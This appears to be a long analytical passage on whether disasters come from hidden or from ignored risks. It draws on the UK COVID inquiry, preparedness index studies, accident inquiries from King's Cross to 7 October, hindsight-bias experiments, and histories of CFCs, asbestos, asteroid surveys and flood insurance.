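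Hallett concludes that "the UK prepared for the wrong pandemic". Hancock told her that a bigger mistake was planning to deal with a disaster instead of preventing it. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, said he "half" agreed. Hancock had an interest in blaming a plan he inherited, though he had also been responsible for it for a year and a half before the pandemic. If he is right, Britain would have been badly prepared even for influenza, the danger it had studied most, and part of the failure was neglect of a visible risk.

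Mengesha and colleagues offer another explanation, that British planners failed to anticipate transmission from people without symptoms. That is a fair criticism of the scenario based on SARS, but it fits the influenza plan less well because influenza also spreads before symptoms appear. The influenza planners assumed that the virus would get through but prepared too few ways to slow it.

Hallett knew which disease had arrived, so hindsight may have biased her judgment. She accepts that putting influenza first was understandable, and that it would have been unreasonable to expect Britain to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on this scale. But some of the criticism dates from before the pandemic. In 2010 Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to swine flu for the government, worried that officials might treat a single worst-case scenario as a prediction. Outbreaks of SARS and MERS,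 both severe coronavirus diseases, had also shown before 2020 what such viruses could do. Hallett therefore rejects the claim by several witnesses and departments that COVID-19 was a black swan.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible for the risk assessments, said her staff did not have the capacity to develop several pandemic scenarios. Whitty and Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, wanted to prepare capabilities that officials could combine to suit whatever disease appeared. Hallett recommends both a wider range of scenarios and more attention to capabilities. The UK Government (2025) conceded in its response that the country had been less prepared than it should have been. Hallett says better preparation might have avoided some of the deaths and costs, but gives no estimate.

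### Did preparedness scores predict deaths?

Other countries provide a broader test. The Global Health Security Index, published in late 2019, scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks of any disease. According to *Countries’ progress towards Global Health Security (GHS) increased health systems resilience*, the index combines 37 indicators in six categories and gives them equal weight. If general preparedness works, countries with high scores should have had fewer deaths from COVID-19.

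At first they seemed to have had more. The United States and the United Kingdom had the two highest scores, yet both did "spectacularly badly", according to *Explaining covid-19 performance*, an article in the medical journal BMJ. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) found that scores did not correlate with how quickly countries detected the disease or how many people died of it.

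Such results depended heavily on when deaths were counted. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) compared the United Kingdom and the larger members of the European Union. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher preparedness scores tended to have more deaths per person, with a correlation of 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores now tended to have fewer deaths per person.

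A country that tests few people reports few cases, so it can look successful even if it is poorly prepared. Older populations also have higher death rates. CIDRAP's *Study finds strong link between pandemic preparedness and fewer COVID deaths* describes research that adjusted for age and found that better-prepared countries had fewer deaths, as the index's makers had expected. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found no relationship between a country's score and its reported cases, but a 10 per cent higher score was associated with 13.5 per cent fewer estimated infections in the first 100 days.

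Wealth is harder to separate from preparedness. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared preparedness scores with excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number that earlier trends would predict. This avoids the problem of unreported cases. Across 59 countries, those with higher scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But advanced economies had higher scores than emerging ones (an average of 58 against 47) and also fewer excess deaths. Within each group, the relationship was weaker and in most years not statistically significant.

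They infer that the index mainly measures how wealthy and well run a country is. Wildavsky might have welcomed that conclusion, since he thought wealth was one of the best general protections. Splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a real effect harder to detect, so the result doesn't show that preparedness is useless. The study also used the index's 2021 edition, so it doesn't strictly test what the 2019 scores predicted.

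Only two of the index's six categories had a clear relationship with excess deaths in 2021. These were early detection and what the index calls risk environment, meaning a country's general stability and resources. Early detection is a general protection because a surveillance system can pick up many different diseases, including new ones. If this result is right, some of the most useful general protection works by helping people notice a danger sooner.

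Defenders of such scores, including Think Global Health, reply that the scores have a practical purpose and were never meant to predict health outcomes. That is a fair defence of using them to find gaps, but a poor reason to treat a high score as evidence of safety, as many people in Britain did before 2020. Hallett remarks that if anyone had asked what the country was prepared for, the only honest answer would have been that it was prepared to carry out the 2011 plan.

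### Scenarios that tilt a general plan

American emergency planners explicitly aim for "all-hazards" planning, in which the same capabilities serve for floods, epidemics, attacks and anything else. To decide which capabilities the country needed, officials drew up 15 national planning scenarios and compiled a single list of what they would require. Twelve of the scenarios concerned terrorism, which, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, skewed the list towards what a terrorist attack would require, at the expense of other threats.

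Suppose that planners rank capabilities by how many of 15 scenarios each would help in, and that 12 of those scenarios are terrorist attacks. A capability that is useful in every attack and nowhere else scores 12, while one that is useful in every other emergency but in no attack scores 3. The first looks four times as general only because the planners chose mostly attacks. They have also implicitly predicted that all 15 scenarios are equally likely, because they count each one once.

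Planners can reduce this bias by choosing scenarios systematically. Mengesha and colleagues, who developed their method for AI emergencies, start with a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether somebody caused the emergency on purpose. Three questions give eight combinations of answers, and the planners write a scenario for each. Deliberate attacks then make up half the list instead of four fifths. Mengesha and colleagues admit that the choice of questions can still be biased, but other people can see the questions and object.

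British planners had influenza in mind when they designed measures that were supposed to be general, and American planners had terrorism in mind. A danger that nobody has imagined may not fit the assumptions behind such measures, just as it may be missing from a list of threats. Even spare hospital beds help only against dangers that leave injured people enough time to reach a hospital.

### Shared causes and permanent losses

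Several layers of general protection can fail together. In the earlier example of two safety devices with yearly tests, the average probability that both were dead in an emergency was about 0.000026, assuming that they failed independently. Now suppose that 5 per cent of faults disable both at once, perhaps because the same technician miscalibrated them. With $\beta$ for this share, such faults alone contribute

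$$\beta\,\frac{\lambda T}{2} = 0.05 \times 0.0044 = 0.00022,$$

and the total is about nine times the original figure. Adding a third identical device would hardly help if the same faults disabled it too.

Engineers can reduce this problem by using devices of different designs, which is why Vogel and Langendörfer list diversity alongside redundancy. But they have to guess which weaknesses the devices might share, and a hidden threat may involve one they overlooked. An opponent who is hiding a plan can deliberately look for such a weakness.

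Some general measures also depend on people noticing the danger in time. Spare beds and backup power are already in place when an emergency starts, but a government will not impose masks, distancing or a lockdown until it knows there is an epidemic. A lockdown can slow almost any disease that spreads through close contact, but its economic cost is another reason to delay. British officials later estimated that lockdown was partly why the economy shrank by 25 per cent between February and April 2020.

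Resilience is least useful when the loss is permanent. An insurer can pay for a new house and a government can support people who have lost their jobs, but neither can bring back the dead. The 44 per cent threshold is based on the assumption that the general measure averts 40 per cent of the loss from any threat. Suppose the measure works by repairing damage afterwards and can repair 80 per cent of the repairable loss. If half of the loss is repairable, the measure recovers 40 per cent of the total, as before. If only a tenth is repairable, it recovers just 8 per cent, and the specific measure becomes the better choice once A has more than a 9 per cent chance of being the threat that occurs.

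Wildavsky's argument relies on people learning from dangers after they appear, so it works best for dangers that are small at first or affect only a few places. If the first occurrence could destroy the whole society, people may never get to apply the lesson. They then have to prevent that first occurrence, either by identifying the danger in advance or with general protective measures.

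## Were past disasters unseen or ignored?

People usually need some warning sign to stop a danger before it first occurs. Those who think neglect of visible risks is the larger problem expect that somebody ignored such a sign before most disasters, while those who think hidden risks are harder to guard against expect that the sign was often missing or too unclear to interpret. Official inquiries should help settle this, since they record who knew what and when.

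### Turner's incubation period

The British sociologist Barry Turner was one of the first to study public inquiries into disasters as a group. *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976) compared the inquiries into three major disasters. His book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) drew on inquiries into British accidents over 11 years.

Turner found that disasters had usually been developing for years. People start with accepted beliefs about a hazard and take precautions based on them. During what he called the incubation period, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate, and people either don't notice them or misunderstand them. A trigger then turns the accumulated problems into a disaster, and people have to change their beliefs.

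One of his three cases was Aberfan, a Welsh village where a heap of coal mine waste slid onto a school in October 1966 and killed 144 people, most of them children. The local council had written to the National Coal Board in 1963 about the danger from slurry tipped behind the school. The discussion that followed was mostly about slurry, and nobody checked whether the heap itself was stable.

Bills, Costello and Cattani (2023), in *Barry Turner*, set out his four classes of events that went unnoticed or misunderstood:

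- People had mistaken assumptions. They held rigid beliefs, dismissed complaints from outsiders, or concentrated on a "decoy", a problem that drew attention away from a bigger one.
- Information was hard to handle, because the situation was complicated, there was too much noise, or strangers on the site behaved in ways nobody had planned for.
- People broke safety rules without anyone noticing, often because the rules were out of date or little known.
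- People were reluctant to fear the worst, so they played down a danger as it emerged.

At Aberfan, the council and the Coal Board misread the hazard, in the sense used here. Both knew of a danger from the tips, but they were discussing the wrong one, the slurry, which seems to have distracted them from the real danger.

Turner also asked what stops people from using advance warnings. Ansell's *Disaster Incubation* quotes a summary of his answer by the sociologist Andrew Hopkins, which lists five obstacles. The information may be completely unknown, or people may note it without appreciating it. They may also fail to put the pieces together, fail to pass bad news up to senior managers, or have no category in which the information fits. The danger is hidden from everyone only in the first case. When bad news doesn't reach senior managers, somebody probably understood the danger but lacked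 the power to act. In the other three cases, the danger was partly visible.

Turner's definitions make this result look a little stronger than it is. He counted an event as part of the incubation period only if people had failed to perceive it or had misperceived it. If the only cause was a poor response to a recognised warning, he was more inclined to call the outcome an accident than a disaster. A plainly ignored warning was therefore less likely to appear among his disasters.

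Later writers have used the idea more loosely. Shaba (2015), in *What can we learn from the various non-technical accident causation theories?*, lists several possible causes under the theme of missed hazards, including hazards hidden by a system's complexity and hazards that people noticed but did nothing about. So when a disaster is said to have "incubated", people may or may not have seen it coming.

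Turner thought that major disasters could be foreseen and prevented. The American sociologist Charles Perrow disagreed about some of them, arguing in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that small faults in a complicated system sometimes combine in ways that nobody could predict. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a blocked filter, closed backup valves, a relief valve in the wrong position and a misleading indicator light together led to a partial meltdown. Each fault was ordinary, so none stood out as a warning. But Perrow thought that most accidents in risky systems "stemmed from a major failure that could have been prevented", as Bills and colleagues quote him.

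### The fire at King's Cross

On the evening of 18 November 1987, a passenger at King's Cross Underground station in London reported a small fire beneath a wooden escalator. About 15 minutes later, flames burst into the ticket hall, and 31 people died. The most likely cause was a lit match that had fallen through a gap in the escalator onto grease and litter.

The official inquiry, led by the barrister Desmond Fennell, found that there had been more than 400 earlier escalator fires. Anderson (2010), in *Managing information*, puts the number of earlier fires across the Underground at about 800. Staff called the fires "smoulderings". Managers regarded fires as inevitable on such an old railway. Because none of the escalator fires had killed anyone, they believed there would always be time to get passengers out.

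As with the levee that had held for 20 years, a record without disasters was only weak evidence of safety. If one escalator fire in 400 were deadly on average, there would still be a 37 per cent chance that the first 400 killed nobody. The managers had good evidence that a typical fire was harmless, but much weaker evidence about the worst fire they might face.

The hazard of fire was visible, but even experts had a poor understanding of how fast such a fire could grow. Investigators came to understand the "trench effect" only when they modelled the fire on a computer and then in a scale replica. The flames had lain flat in the sloping trench of the escalator, heated the wood ahead of them and shot up into the hall.

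Knowing about the trench effect would have given managers a stronger reason to act, but they did not need to know about it to take the obvious precautions. They could have cleaned out the grease, replaced the wooden panels and called the fire brigade to every fire, however small. King's Cross was therefore mainly a case of neglect, though the managers underestimated the danger they were neglecting.

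### The Aloha Airlines accident

Five months later, a Boeing 737 flying between two Hawaiian islands lost an 18-foot section of its roof at 24,000 feet. The pilots landed the plane, Aloha Airlines Flight 243, but a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, was swept out and died. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) uses the accident to argue that some disasters give no warning that anyone could have recognised beforehand.

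Engineers knew that the skins of some early 737s tended to crack, but they thought this was safe. They expected cracks to grow slowly enough for routine inspections to find them. Metal strips called tear straps also divided the skin into panels 10 inches square. If the skin did tear, the straps were supposed to redirect the tear so that a single panel flapped open and let the air out gently. The design allowed for a tear of up to 40 inches.

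Boeing had tested both beliefs. Its engineers drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section of fuselage to imitate debris from a broken engine, and the skin flapped open as planned. They also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice as often as they expected in an aircraft's life, without producing a major crack.

The test fuselage was new, dry and properly glued. The Aloha aircraft was built in 1969, had spent years in warm, salty air and had gaps in the bonding between its metal sheets. Salt water got into the gaps, corroded the metal and forced the sheets apart, which put more stress on the rivets. Tiny cracks formed around many neighbouring rivet holes. Each crack was almost impossible to see, but they lay in a row and could suddenly join into one longer than 40 inches, too long for the tear straps to stop.

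Downer calls this an "epistemic accident", meaning one caused by a technical belief that was reasonable to hold but false. No test can reproduce every condition in which an aircraft will fly, so engineers have to judge which conditions matter, using the same theory they are trying to test. Boeing's engineers tested for engine debris because they expected it to cause the largest tears. Such accidents should be more common in novel technologies, where engineers have less experience. They are also likely to recur until somebody discovers that the belief is false, whereas the coincidences at Three Mile Island may never happen again.

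The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the accident, put more of the blame on people, giving the probable cause as the airline's failure to detect the damage during maintenance. It also criticised the FAA, which had required airlines to inspect only some of the joints that Boeing had recommended checking. A passenger told investigators that she had noticed a crack in the fuselage while boarding and had said nothing.

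Downer replies that American accident reports conventionally assign blame and that maintenance always looks messier up close than on paper. The airline also protested that it had complied with the regulator's requirements. These points are reasonable, but somebody had still noticed the cracking, and Boeing had recommended wider inspections that might have caught it. Nobody seems to have appreciated, though, how quickly small cracks could become a large one.

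His more general argument is harder to dispute. If reasonable beliefs are sometimes false, some accidents will happen even to careful people. But we can't infer how many, because almost any accident could be classed as epistemic or as neglect, depending on how generously one judges which beliefs were reasonable.

### The attacks of 2001 and 2023

The hijackers of 11 September 2001 hid their plan, but American agencies had information about parts of it in their files. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix warned that bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. In August, agents in Minnesota arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a student whose behaviour had alarmed his flying instructors. The CIA had known since early 2000 that one of the future hijackers held an American visa, but did not have him put on a watchlist until late August 2001.

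The 9/11 Commission found failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. The failure of imagination supports the view that disasters come from unseen risks, and the other three give at least some support to the view that they come from ignored ones. No single official had all the clues, and officials misread those that did surface, although the most senior among them knew that bin Laden wanted to attack.

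On 7 October 2023, fighters led by the Palestinian group Hamas broke through the fence around Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages. Israel's army and its internal security service, Shin Bet, published summaries of their own inquiries in early 2025. Well before that day, both had obtained versions of a Hamas plan for a mass attack, which the Israelis called "Jericho Wall". Intelligence officers thought the plan was beyond Hamas's ability and believed the group's leaders wanted calm and economic benefits. The night before the attack, they saw unusual signs, including the activation of Israeli SIM cards in Gaza, but did not conclude that a major attack was coming.

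An organisation investigating itself may have reasons to describe negligence as an intellectual mistake, or to blame someone else, so these findings deserve some caution. But in both accounts, officials had the plan on paper and did not believe the danger was real. Hamas concealed the date of the attack, and it had encouraged the officials' disbelief by staying out of recent fighting between Israel and another armed group in Gaza.

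| Disaster | What was known beforehand | What was hidden | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| King's Cross, 1987 | Escalators often caught fire | How fast such a fire could grow (poorly understood) | Visible and ignored |
| Aloha 243, 1988 | Some early 737s tended to crack | The cracks themselves (undetected) and how they could join (poorly understood) | Disputed between a false belief and poor maintenance |
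| 11 September 2001 | Al Qaeda wanted to attack the United States | The plot (concealed) and the meaning of scattered clues (misread) | Concealed, then misread |
| 7 October 2023 | Hamas had a plan for a mass attack | The date (concealed) and how seriously to take the plan (misread) | Misread |

In all four cases, someone had at least partly imagined the kind of harm that occurred. This may be because truly unimagined disasters are rare, and it may also be because investigators searching a large organisation's files after a disaster can nearly always find someone who once mentioned something similar. The four cases are too few and too famous to show what is typical.

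### What people think they would have known

The investigators who sorted through these files already knew the outcome. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1975) measured how much knowing an outcome changes people's judgment. He gave volunteers a short description of a little-known war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. One group did not learn the outcome, and each of the other groups read that a different one of the four had happened. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the events described.

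| Outcome | Average estimate by people not told the outcome | Average estimate by people told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

People thought that whichever of the four endings they read about had been more likely, by 15 to 23 percentage points. They also changed their minds about which facts in the description were relevant. At most one of the endings was true, so their judgments could not have become more accurate in all four groups.

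In a second experiment, Fischhoff told people the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still overestimated what they would have known. In a third, people overestimated what others had known. An investigator makes much the same judgment when deciding whether a manager should have seen a disaster coming.

Unlike volunteers reading about an obscure war, professional investigators have months to work and can read what people wrote at the time. These documents help because their dates show what was written before the disaster. They help less in judging how alarming a memo should have seemed when it arrived among all the others.

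The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003 after debris from its fuel tank damaged a wing. Anderson notes that material from the tank had hit the shuttle on 79 of the 113 earlier missions, and concludes that the failure to learn from this and other warnings made a disaster "inevitable". Before the accident, however, those 79 flights could also be seen as evidence that the impacts were survivable. They were weak evidence, for the same reason the harmless escalator fires were, but a disaster was not inevitable on any given flight.

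Turner cautioned against judging decision-makers too harshly using knowledge they did not have. The 9/11 Commission wrote that it had "the benefit and the handicap of hindsight". Knowing about hindsight bias may not remove it, since people in Fischhoff's second experiment showed it even while trying to set aside what they knew.

### The warnings that inquiries leave out

Inquiries, like histories of intelligence, concentrate on failures, so even an investigator with no hindsight bias would be studying an unrepresentative set of warnings. Perrow, whom Bills and colleagues quote, complained that accident investigations leave out similar systems that did not fail.

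Suppose 105 dangers arise, each of which will cause a disaster unless somebody acts. A hundred come with a clear warning and five with none. Managers act in time on 80 of the hundred, and nothing stops the five. Inquiries into the resulting 25 disasters find an ignored warning behind 20 of them, or 80 per cent. A reader of those inquiries could fairly say that neglect causes most disasters, even though only 20 per cent of the visible dangers ended in disaster, compared with all of the hidden ones.

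These numbers are invented, and others would give a different answer. If managers acted on only 10 of the hundred warnings, and general protection stopped four of the five hidden dangers, a larger share of the visible dangers would end in disaster. Inquiries would record the 90 disasters with warnings and the one without, but not the 14 dangers that were stopped. Neglect could therefore cause most disasters even if an individual hidden danger is harder to guard against than a visible one. Much of the disagreement between the two views may come from treating what causes most disasters and which kind of danger is harder to guard against as the same question.

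Inquiries also leave out warnings that were wrong. Suppose that managers received 100 correct warnings and 900 about dangers that did not exist. None of the 900 led to a disaster, so none appears in an inquiry. The ignored warnings in the record are therefore all correct, and ignoring them looks foolish, even though nine in ten of the warnings the managers received were wrong.

In the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 environmental and health scares that other writers had described as false alarms. They confirmed only four cases in which regulators had acted against a danger that turned out to be absent or negligible. One was the American vaccination campaign of 1976 against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and the others concerned the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize.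 Many of the other 84 scares turned out to be real dangers, and the science on some was still unsettled.

The review is good evidence that people call warnings false too readily, but weaker evidence that warnings are usually right. Hansen and Tickner were looking for unnecessary regulation, so they did not count mistaken alarms that regulators had never acted on. They also did not count unsettled cases as false alarms, which keeps the count low. And all 88 cases were well known enough for somebody to cite them in an argument about precaution, so the list would not include an engineer's worried note that turned out to be nothing. Ordinary warnings could therefore be wrong far more often than four times in 88.

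### Recording warnings before the outcome

In a better test, an airline, a railway or an intelligence agency would record every warning when it arrives, with its date, its source, the predicted event and the date by which it was expected. The record would have to keep warnings that nobody believed and warnings that were not followed by a disaster. Researchers could then count how many warnings proved correct, how many of the correct ones led to action, and how many disasters happened without a recorded warning.

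Researchers could ask independent judges who don't know the outcomes to read a mix of correct and mistaken warnings and say which deserved action. If the judges picked most of the correct warnings and few of the mistaken ones, the people in charge had probably neglected dangers they could have seen. If the judges did no better than chance, the dangers had been hidden among false alarms, even if the warnings look obvious today. To compare visible and hidden dangers fairly, researchers would also have to match them for likelihood, severity and how long they had been developing.

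Successful warnings would be the hardest to score. If managers clean the grease from an escalator and no fire follows, the warning may have been correct or there may never have been much danger. An inspection can sometimes show which is true, as when a mechanic measures a reported crack. But a planned attack may leave nothing to measure if the plotters call it off, as Egypt and Syria may have done in May 1973.

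## What changed when a hidden danger became visible

Studying a single hazard before and after people recognised it avoids the problem of matching different dangers. The hazard stays much the same, but from some date somebody with the power to act recognises it for the first time. Protection should follow soon after that date if being hidden was the main obstacle, whereas recognition should change little if neglect is the larger problem.

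### Acting on a theory about ozone

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, blocks much of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts. When Molina and Rowland proposed in 1974 that chlorine from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy it, nobody had measured any loss. The two chemists warned that a 10 per cent loss could cause as many as 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States, and they called for a ban on CFCs in spray cans. Manufacturers objected that the danger was hypothetical. Rowland replied that the safety of releasing CFCs was also a hypothesis, and that the manufacturers had no data to support it.

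In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that the evidence strongly supported the theory that CFCs destroy ozone. History of Information reports calculations from the time that the world would lose 5 to 7 per cent of its ozone by 1995 and 30 to 50 per cent by 2050 if CFC production grew by 10 per cent a year until 1990 and then levelled off. The United States, Canada and Norway banned CFCs in spray cans in 1978.

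The "hole" over Antarctica was discovered in 1985, according to Western Oregon University's *Yet More CFC History*, so these three governments acted on the theory seven years before anyone saw the damage. But the bans covered one use in three countries, and refrigerators and air conditioners still contained the same chemicals.

Even people who accepted the theory had expected a slow, worldwide loss of ozone, not a deep one over a single continent. According to OpenMind, the American scientist Susan Solomon explained a year later that clouds formed in the extreme cold of the polar winter help break down CFCs, releasing chlorine that destroys ozone in the southern spring.

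Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to phase out chemicals that deplete ozone, on 16 September 1987, and it came into force on 1 January 1989, according to the *Montreal Protocol* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. The first version froze production of CFCs and then reduced it in stages, and later amendments made the cuts faster. In *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) credit the treaty with halting 99 per cent of world production of these chemicals.

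The treaty came only two years after the discovery of the hole, but the negotiations that led to it started with a general convention on the ozone layer, which governments had adopted in 1985. Rowland's short account, *This Week's Citation Classic* (1987), attributes that convention to concern about skin cancer, damage to other species and possible changes in climate. Scientists expected these harms but mostly had not yet observed them. The hole probably made governments act faster and agree to more, but nobody can say what they would have done without it.

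### A century of asbestos in Britain

Large-scale asbestos mining began in Canada in 1879, and a year later Turner Brothers was running an asbestos factory in Rochdale, England. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of the first women factory inspectors in Britain, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. A medical inspector had examined the particles under a microscope and found them sharp and jagged, like glass. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, their history for the European Environment Agency, add that two more women inspectors made similar observations in 1909 and 1910. Policymakers and politicians received these reports, which nobody had refuted, but no one acted on them.

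Historians disagree about whether 1898 should count as the year the danger of asbestos was recognised. Bartrip argues in *Too Little Too Late* that there was no compelling medical or scientific evidence against asbestos until the late 1920s. In his view, anyone who sees full recognition in a few scattered early references is relying on hindsight. Greenberg is one of the writers he criticises.

In the early years the danger of asbestos seems to have been poorly understood, and nobody tried very hard to understand it better. In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government inquiry about a patient who had said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. The inquiry could have checked the claim fairly easily but did not. British factory inspectors looked into the matter again in 1912 and 1917 and thought the evidence too weak to justify doing more. But by 1918 insurers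 in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

By 1930 the danger was much harder to doubt. Two government inspectors had examined 363 asbestos workers and found that a quarter had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. Among those employed for 20 years or more, the figure was 66 per cent. Even these figures were probably too low, because the inspectors did not examine people who had left work through illness. The government introduced dust controls in 1931 but prosecuted only two cases under them in the next 37 years. The controls covered only parts of the manufacturing process and left out the people who installed asbestos, who often breathed more dust.

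Then researchers found that asbestos also caused cancer. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that long-serving workers in Rochdale had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer, a result that Turner Brothers' directors had tried to suppress. In 1960 researchers in South Africa described 47 cases of mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. All but two of the patients had been near asbestos, some as children playing on waste dumps. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos was the cause.

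New British regulations in 1969 set a limit on factory dust but took no account of either cancer. An article in The Independent reports that the limit was based on a single study by the asbestos company Turner & Newall, and that one of the men who did the study later admitted it was inadequate. Britain adopted a complete ban in 1998, which took effect in 1999.

Part of this delay would have happened even under a well-meaning government, because diseases caused by asbestos take between 10 and 40 years to appear. By the time doctors could measure the harm from one generation's dust, factories had usually become cleaner, and anyone could say that the new conditions were safe. Murray made a similar claim in 1906, and researchers made it again about the Rochdale factory in 1964. Gee and Greenberg call this gap the "latency lacuna". Gee, who visited asbestos plants in the 1980s as a trade union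 adviser, also met workers who pointed to the healthy pensioners at the company's annual party, a group that did not include colleagues who had died of asbestos diseases.

People therefore knew that asbestos was dangerous, but the effect of the dust they were breathing remained hidden. Action after 1930 was slow partly because the harm took a long time to notice in each new generation of workers.

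The rest of the delay harmed many people. A study for Greenpeace Netherlands, which Gee and Greenberg cite, estimated that a Dutch asbestos ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have prevented about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims. Greenpeace campaigns against such hazards, and a complete ban in 1965 would have been very early, so the figure is best read as an upper estimate. If employers had earlier controlled dust properly to prevent asbestosis, which they knew about, they would also have prevented some of the cancers that nobody had yet discovered.

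### Counting asteroids

Two centuries ago, many people doubted that objects orbiting the sun could hit the Earth, according to the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010). In 1980 scientists proposed that an asteroid had caused the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs. The discovery of a crater about 200 kilometres wide in Mexico supported their proposal, and in the 1990s astronomers watched a comet hit Jupiter. Nobody has seen a large asteroid hit the Earth. The object that exploded over Siberia in 1908 and damaged more than 2,000 square kilometres of forest may have been only a few tens of metres across.

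In 1998 the US Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of the near-Earth objects at least a kilometre wide within ten years. Many experts consider a kilometre the smallest size that could devastate the whole planet. NASA met the target in 2011, about three years late. That year its *WISE Revises Numbers of Asteroids Near Earth* put the number found at 911 of an estimated 981, or 93 per cent.

NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across and estimates that 50 remain undiscovered, so surveys have found about 95 per cent of them. The number found is lower than in 2011, presumably because astronomers have since decided that some of the objects are smaller than a kilometre. If the undiscovered asteroids are as likely to hit the Earth as the known ones, the surveys have reduced the chance of one this size arriving without warning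 by about 95 per cent.

They have done much less about smaller asteroids, which could still destroy a city. In 2005 Congress asked NASA to find 90 per cent of those wider than 140 metres by the end of 2020. By August 2025, nearly five years after the deadline, astronomers had found 11,373, or about 45 per cent, with about 14,000 still to find. A space telescope designed for this search will launch no earlier than September 2027, according to NASA's *Near-Earth Object Surveyor* (2026).

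Stopping an asteroid takes more than finding it. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its path, but The Washington Times (2026) reports that no system is ready to do this in an emergency. The National Academies reported in 2010 that the United States was spending well under $1 million a year on research into such protection.

That may be partly sensible, though it looks like neglect. Once astronomers know an asteroid's orbit, they can usually see that it will miss and doesn't need to be deflected. If they find one on course to hit the Earth in 30 years, engineers will have time to build something better than they could build today. The argument fails for an asteroid that astronomers find only a few months before it arrives. More than half of city-destroying asteroids are still undiscovered, and one of them could be found that late.

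### Flood insurance after a flood

Unlike the people in the other cases, American homeowners could already look up their flood risk. Official maps, which towns must display, show which properties lie in a flood zone. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2013), the economist Justin Gallagher compared the number of flood insurance policies per person before and after large floods across most of the United States between 1990 and 2007. Standard home insurance excludes floods, so people have to buy this cover separately and renew it every year. The federal government sets the price and does not raise it for a home that has flooded.

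The number of flood insurance policies rose by 8 per cent in the year of a flood and was 9 per cent above its pre-flood level a year later. It then declined, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from that level. A 9 per cent rise means only nine more insured households in a town where 100 already had insurance. Diffenbaugh and Burke (2024), in *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption Among US Households*, cite estimates that more than two thirds of American properties exposed to floods have no flood insurance.

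A new flood adds little to what people could already learn from the records. Suppose a town has had 8 floods in 50 years. Someone who uses the whole record puts the yearly chance at 16 per cent, and raises it only to 18 per cent after another flood. Someone who considers just the last ten years, which included one flood, raises the estimate from 10 to 20 per cent after another flood, and lowers it again once that flood is more than ten years old. The homeowners in Gallagher's study behaved much more like the second person, and he found that people who used all 50 years of records would not have produced the pattern he observed. He could not tell whether residents forget old floods or new residents never learn about them.

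Homeowners also responded to floods they saw only on the news. In towns that did not flood but shared a local television market with a town that did, purchases rose about a third as much as in the flooded town. The increase was the same whether or not the two towns had similar histories of flooding, which suggests that people were reacting more to the pictures than to what the flood implied about their own risk.

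People may learn less than even the temporary rise suggests. Kousky (2016), in *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities*, studied states on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts from 2001 to 2010. Flood insurance purchases rose by 7.2 per cent after a hurricane, but the effect was gone within three years. Households that receive federal disaster aid also have to buy flood insurance. When Kousky accounted for that rule, voluntary purchases rose by only 1.5 per cent.

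### How long each delay lasted

In these cases, the noticing delay and the acting delay both depend on which event counts as recognition and which as protection.

| Hazard | Noticing delay | Acting delay |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs and the ozone layer | About 40 years, from the 1930s to 1974 | 4 years to the first aerosol bans, 15 to a treaty in force |
| Asbestos in Britain | 19 years, from 1879 to 1898, or 51 if recognition came in 1930 | 101 years to the ban of 1999, or 69 if recognition came in 1930 |
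| Asteroids over a kilometre wide | No useful starting date, since the hazard is older than humanity; recognition came around 1980 | 31 years until surveys had found 90 per cent; no deflection system ready by 2026 |
| Floods, for American homeowners | Little or none where a map already showed the risk | Under a year for the few who buy insurance after a flood; most do not buy it |

People took longer to act on the danger of asbestos than to notice it, even if Bartrip is right that it was not noticed until the late 1920s. If mesothelioma is treated as a separate danger, noticing took longer. Experts took 85 years from the start of mining to agree that asbestos caused this cancer, and Britain took another 35 to ban the material. For CFCs, noticing the danger took longer than acting on it, whichever reasonable dates are used.

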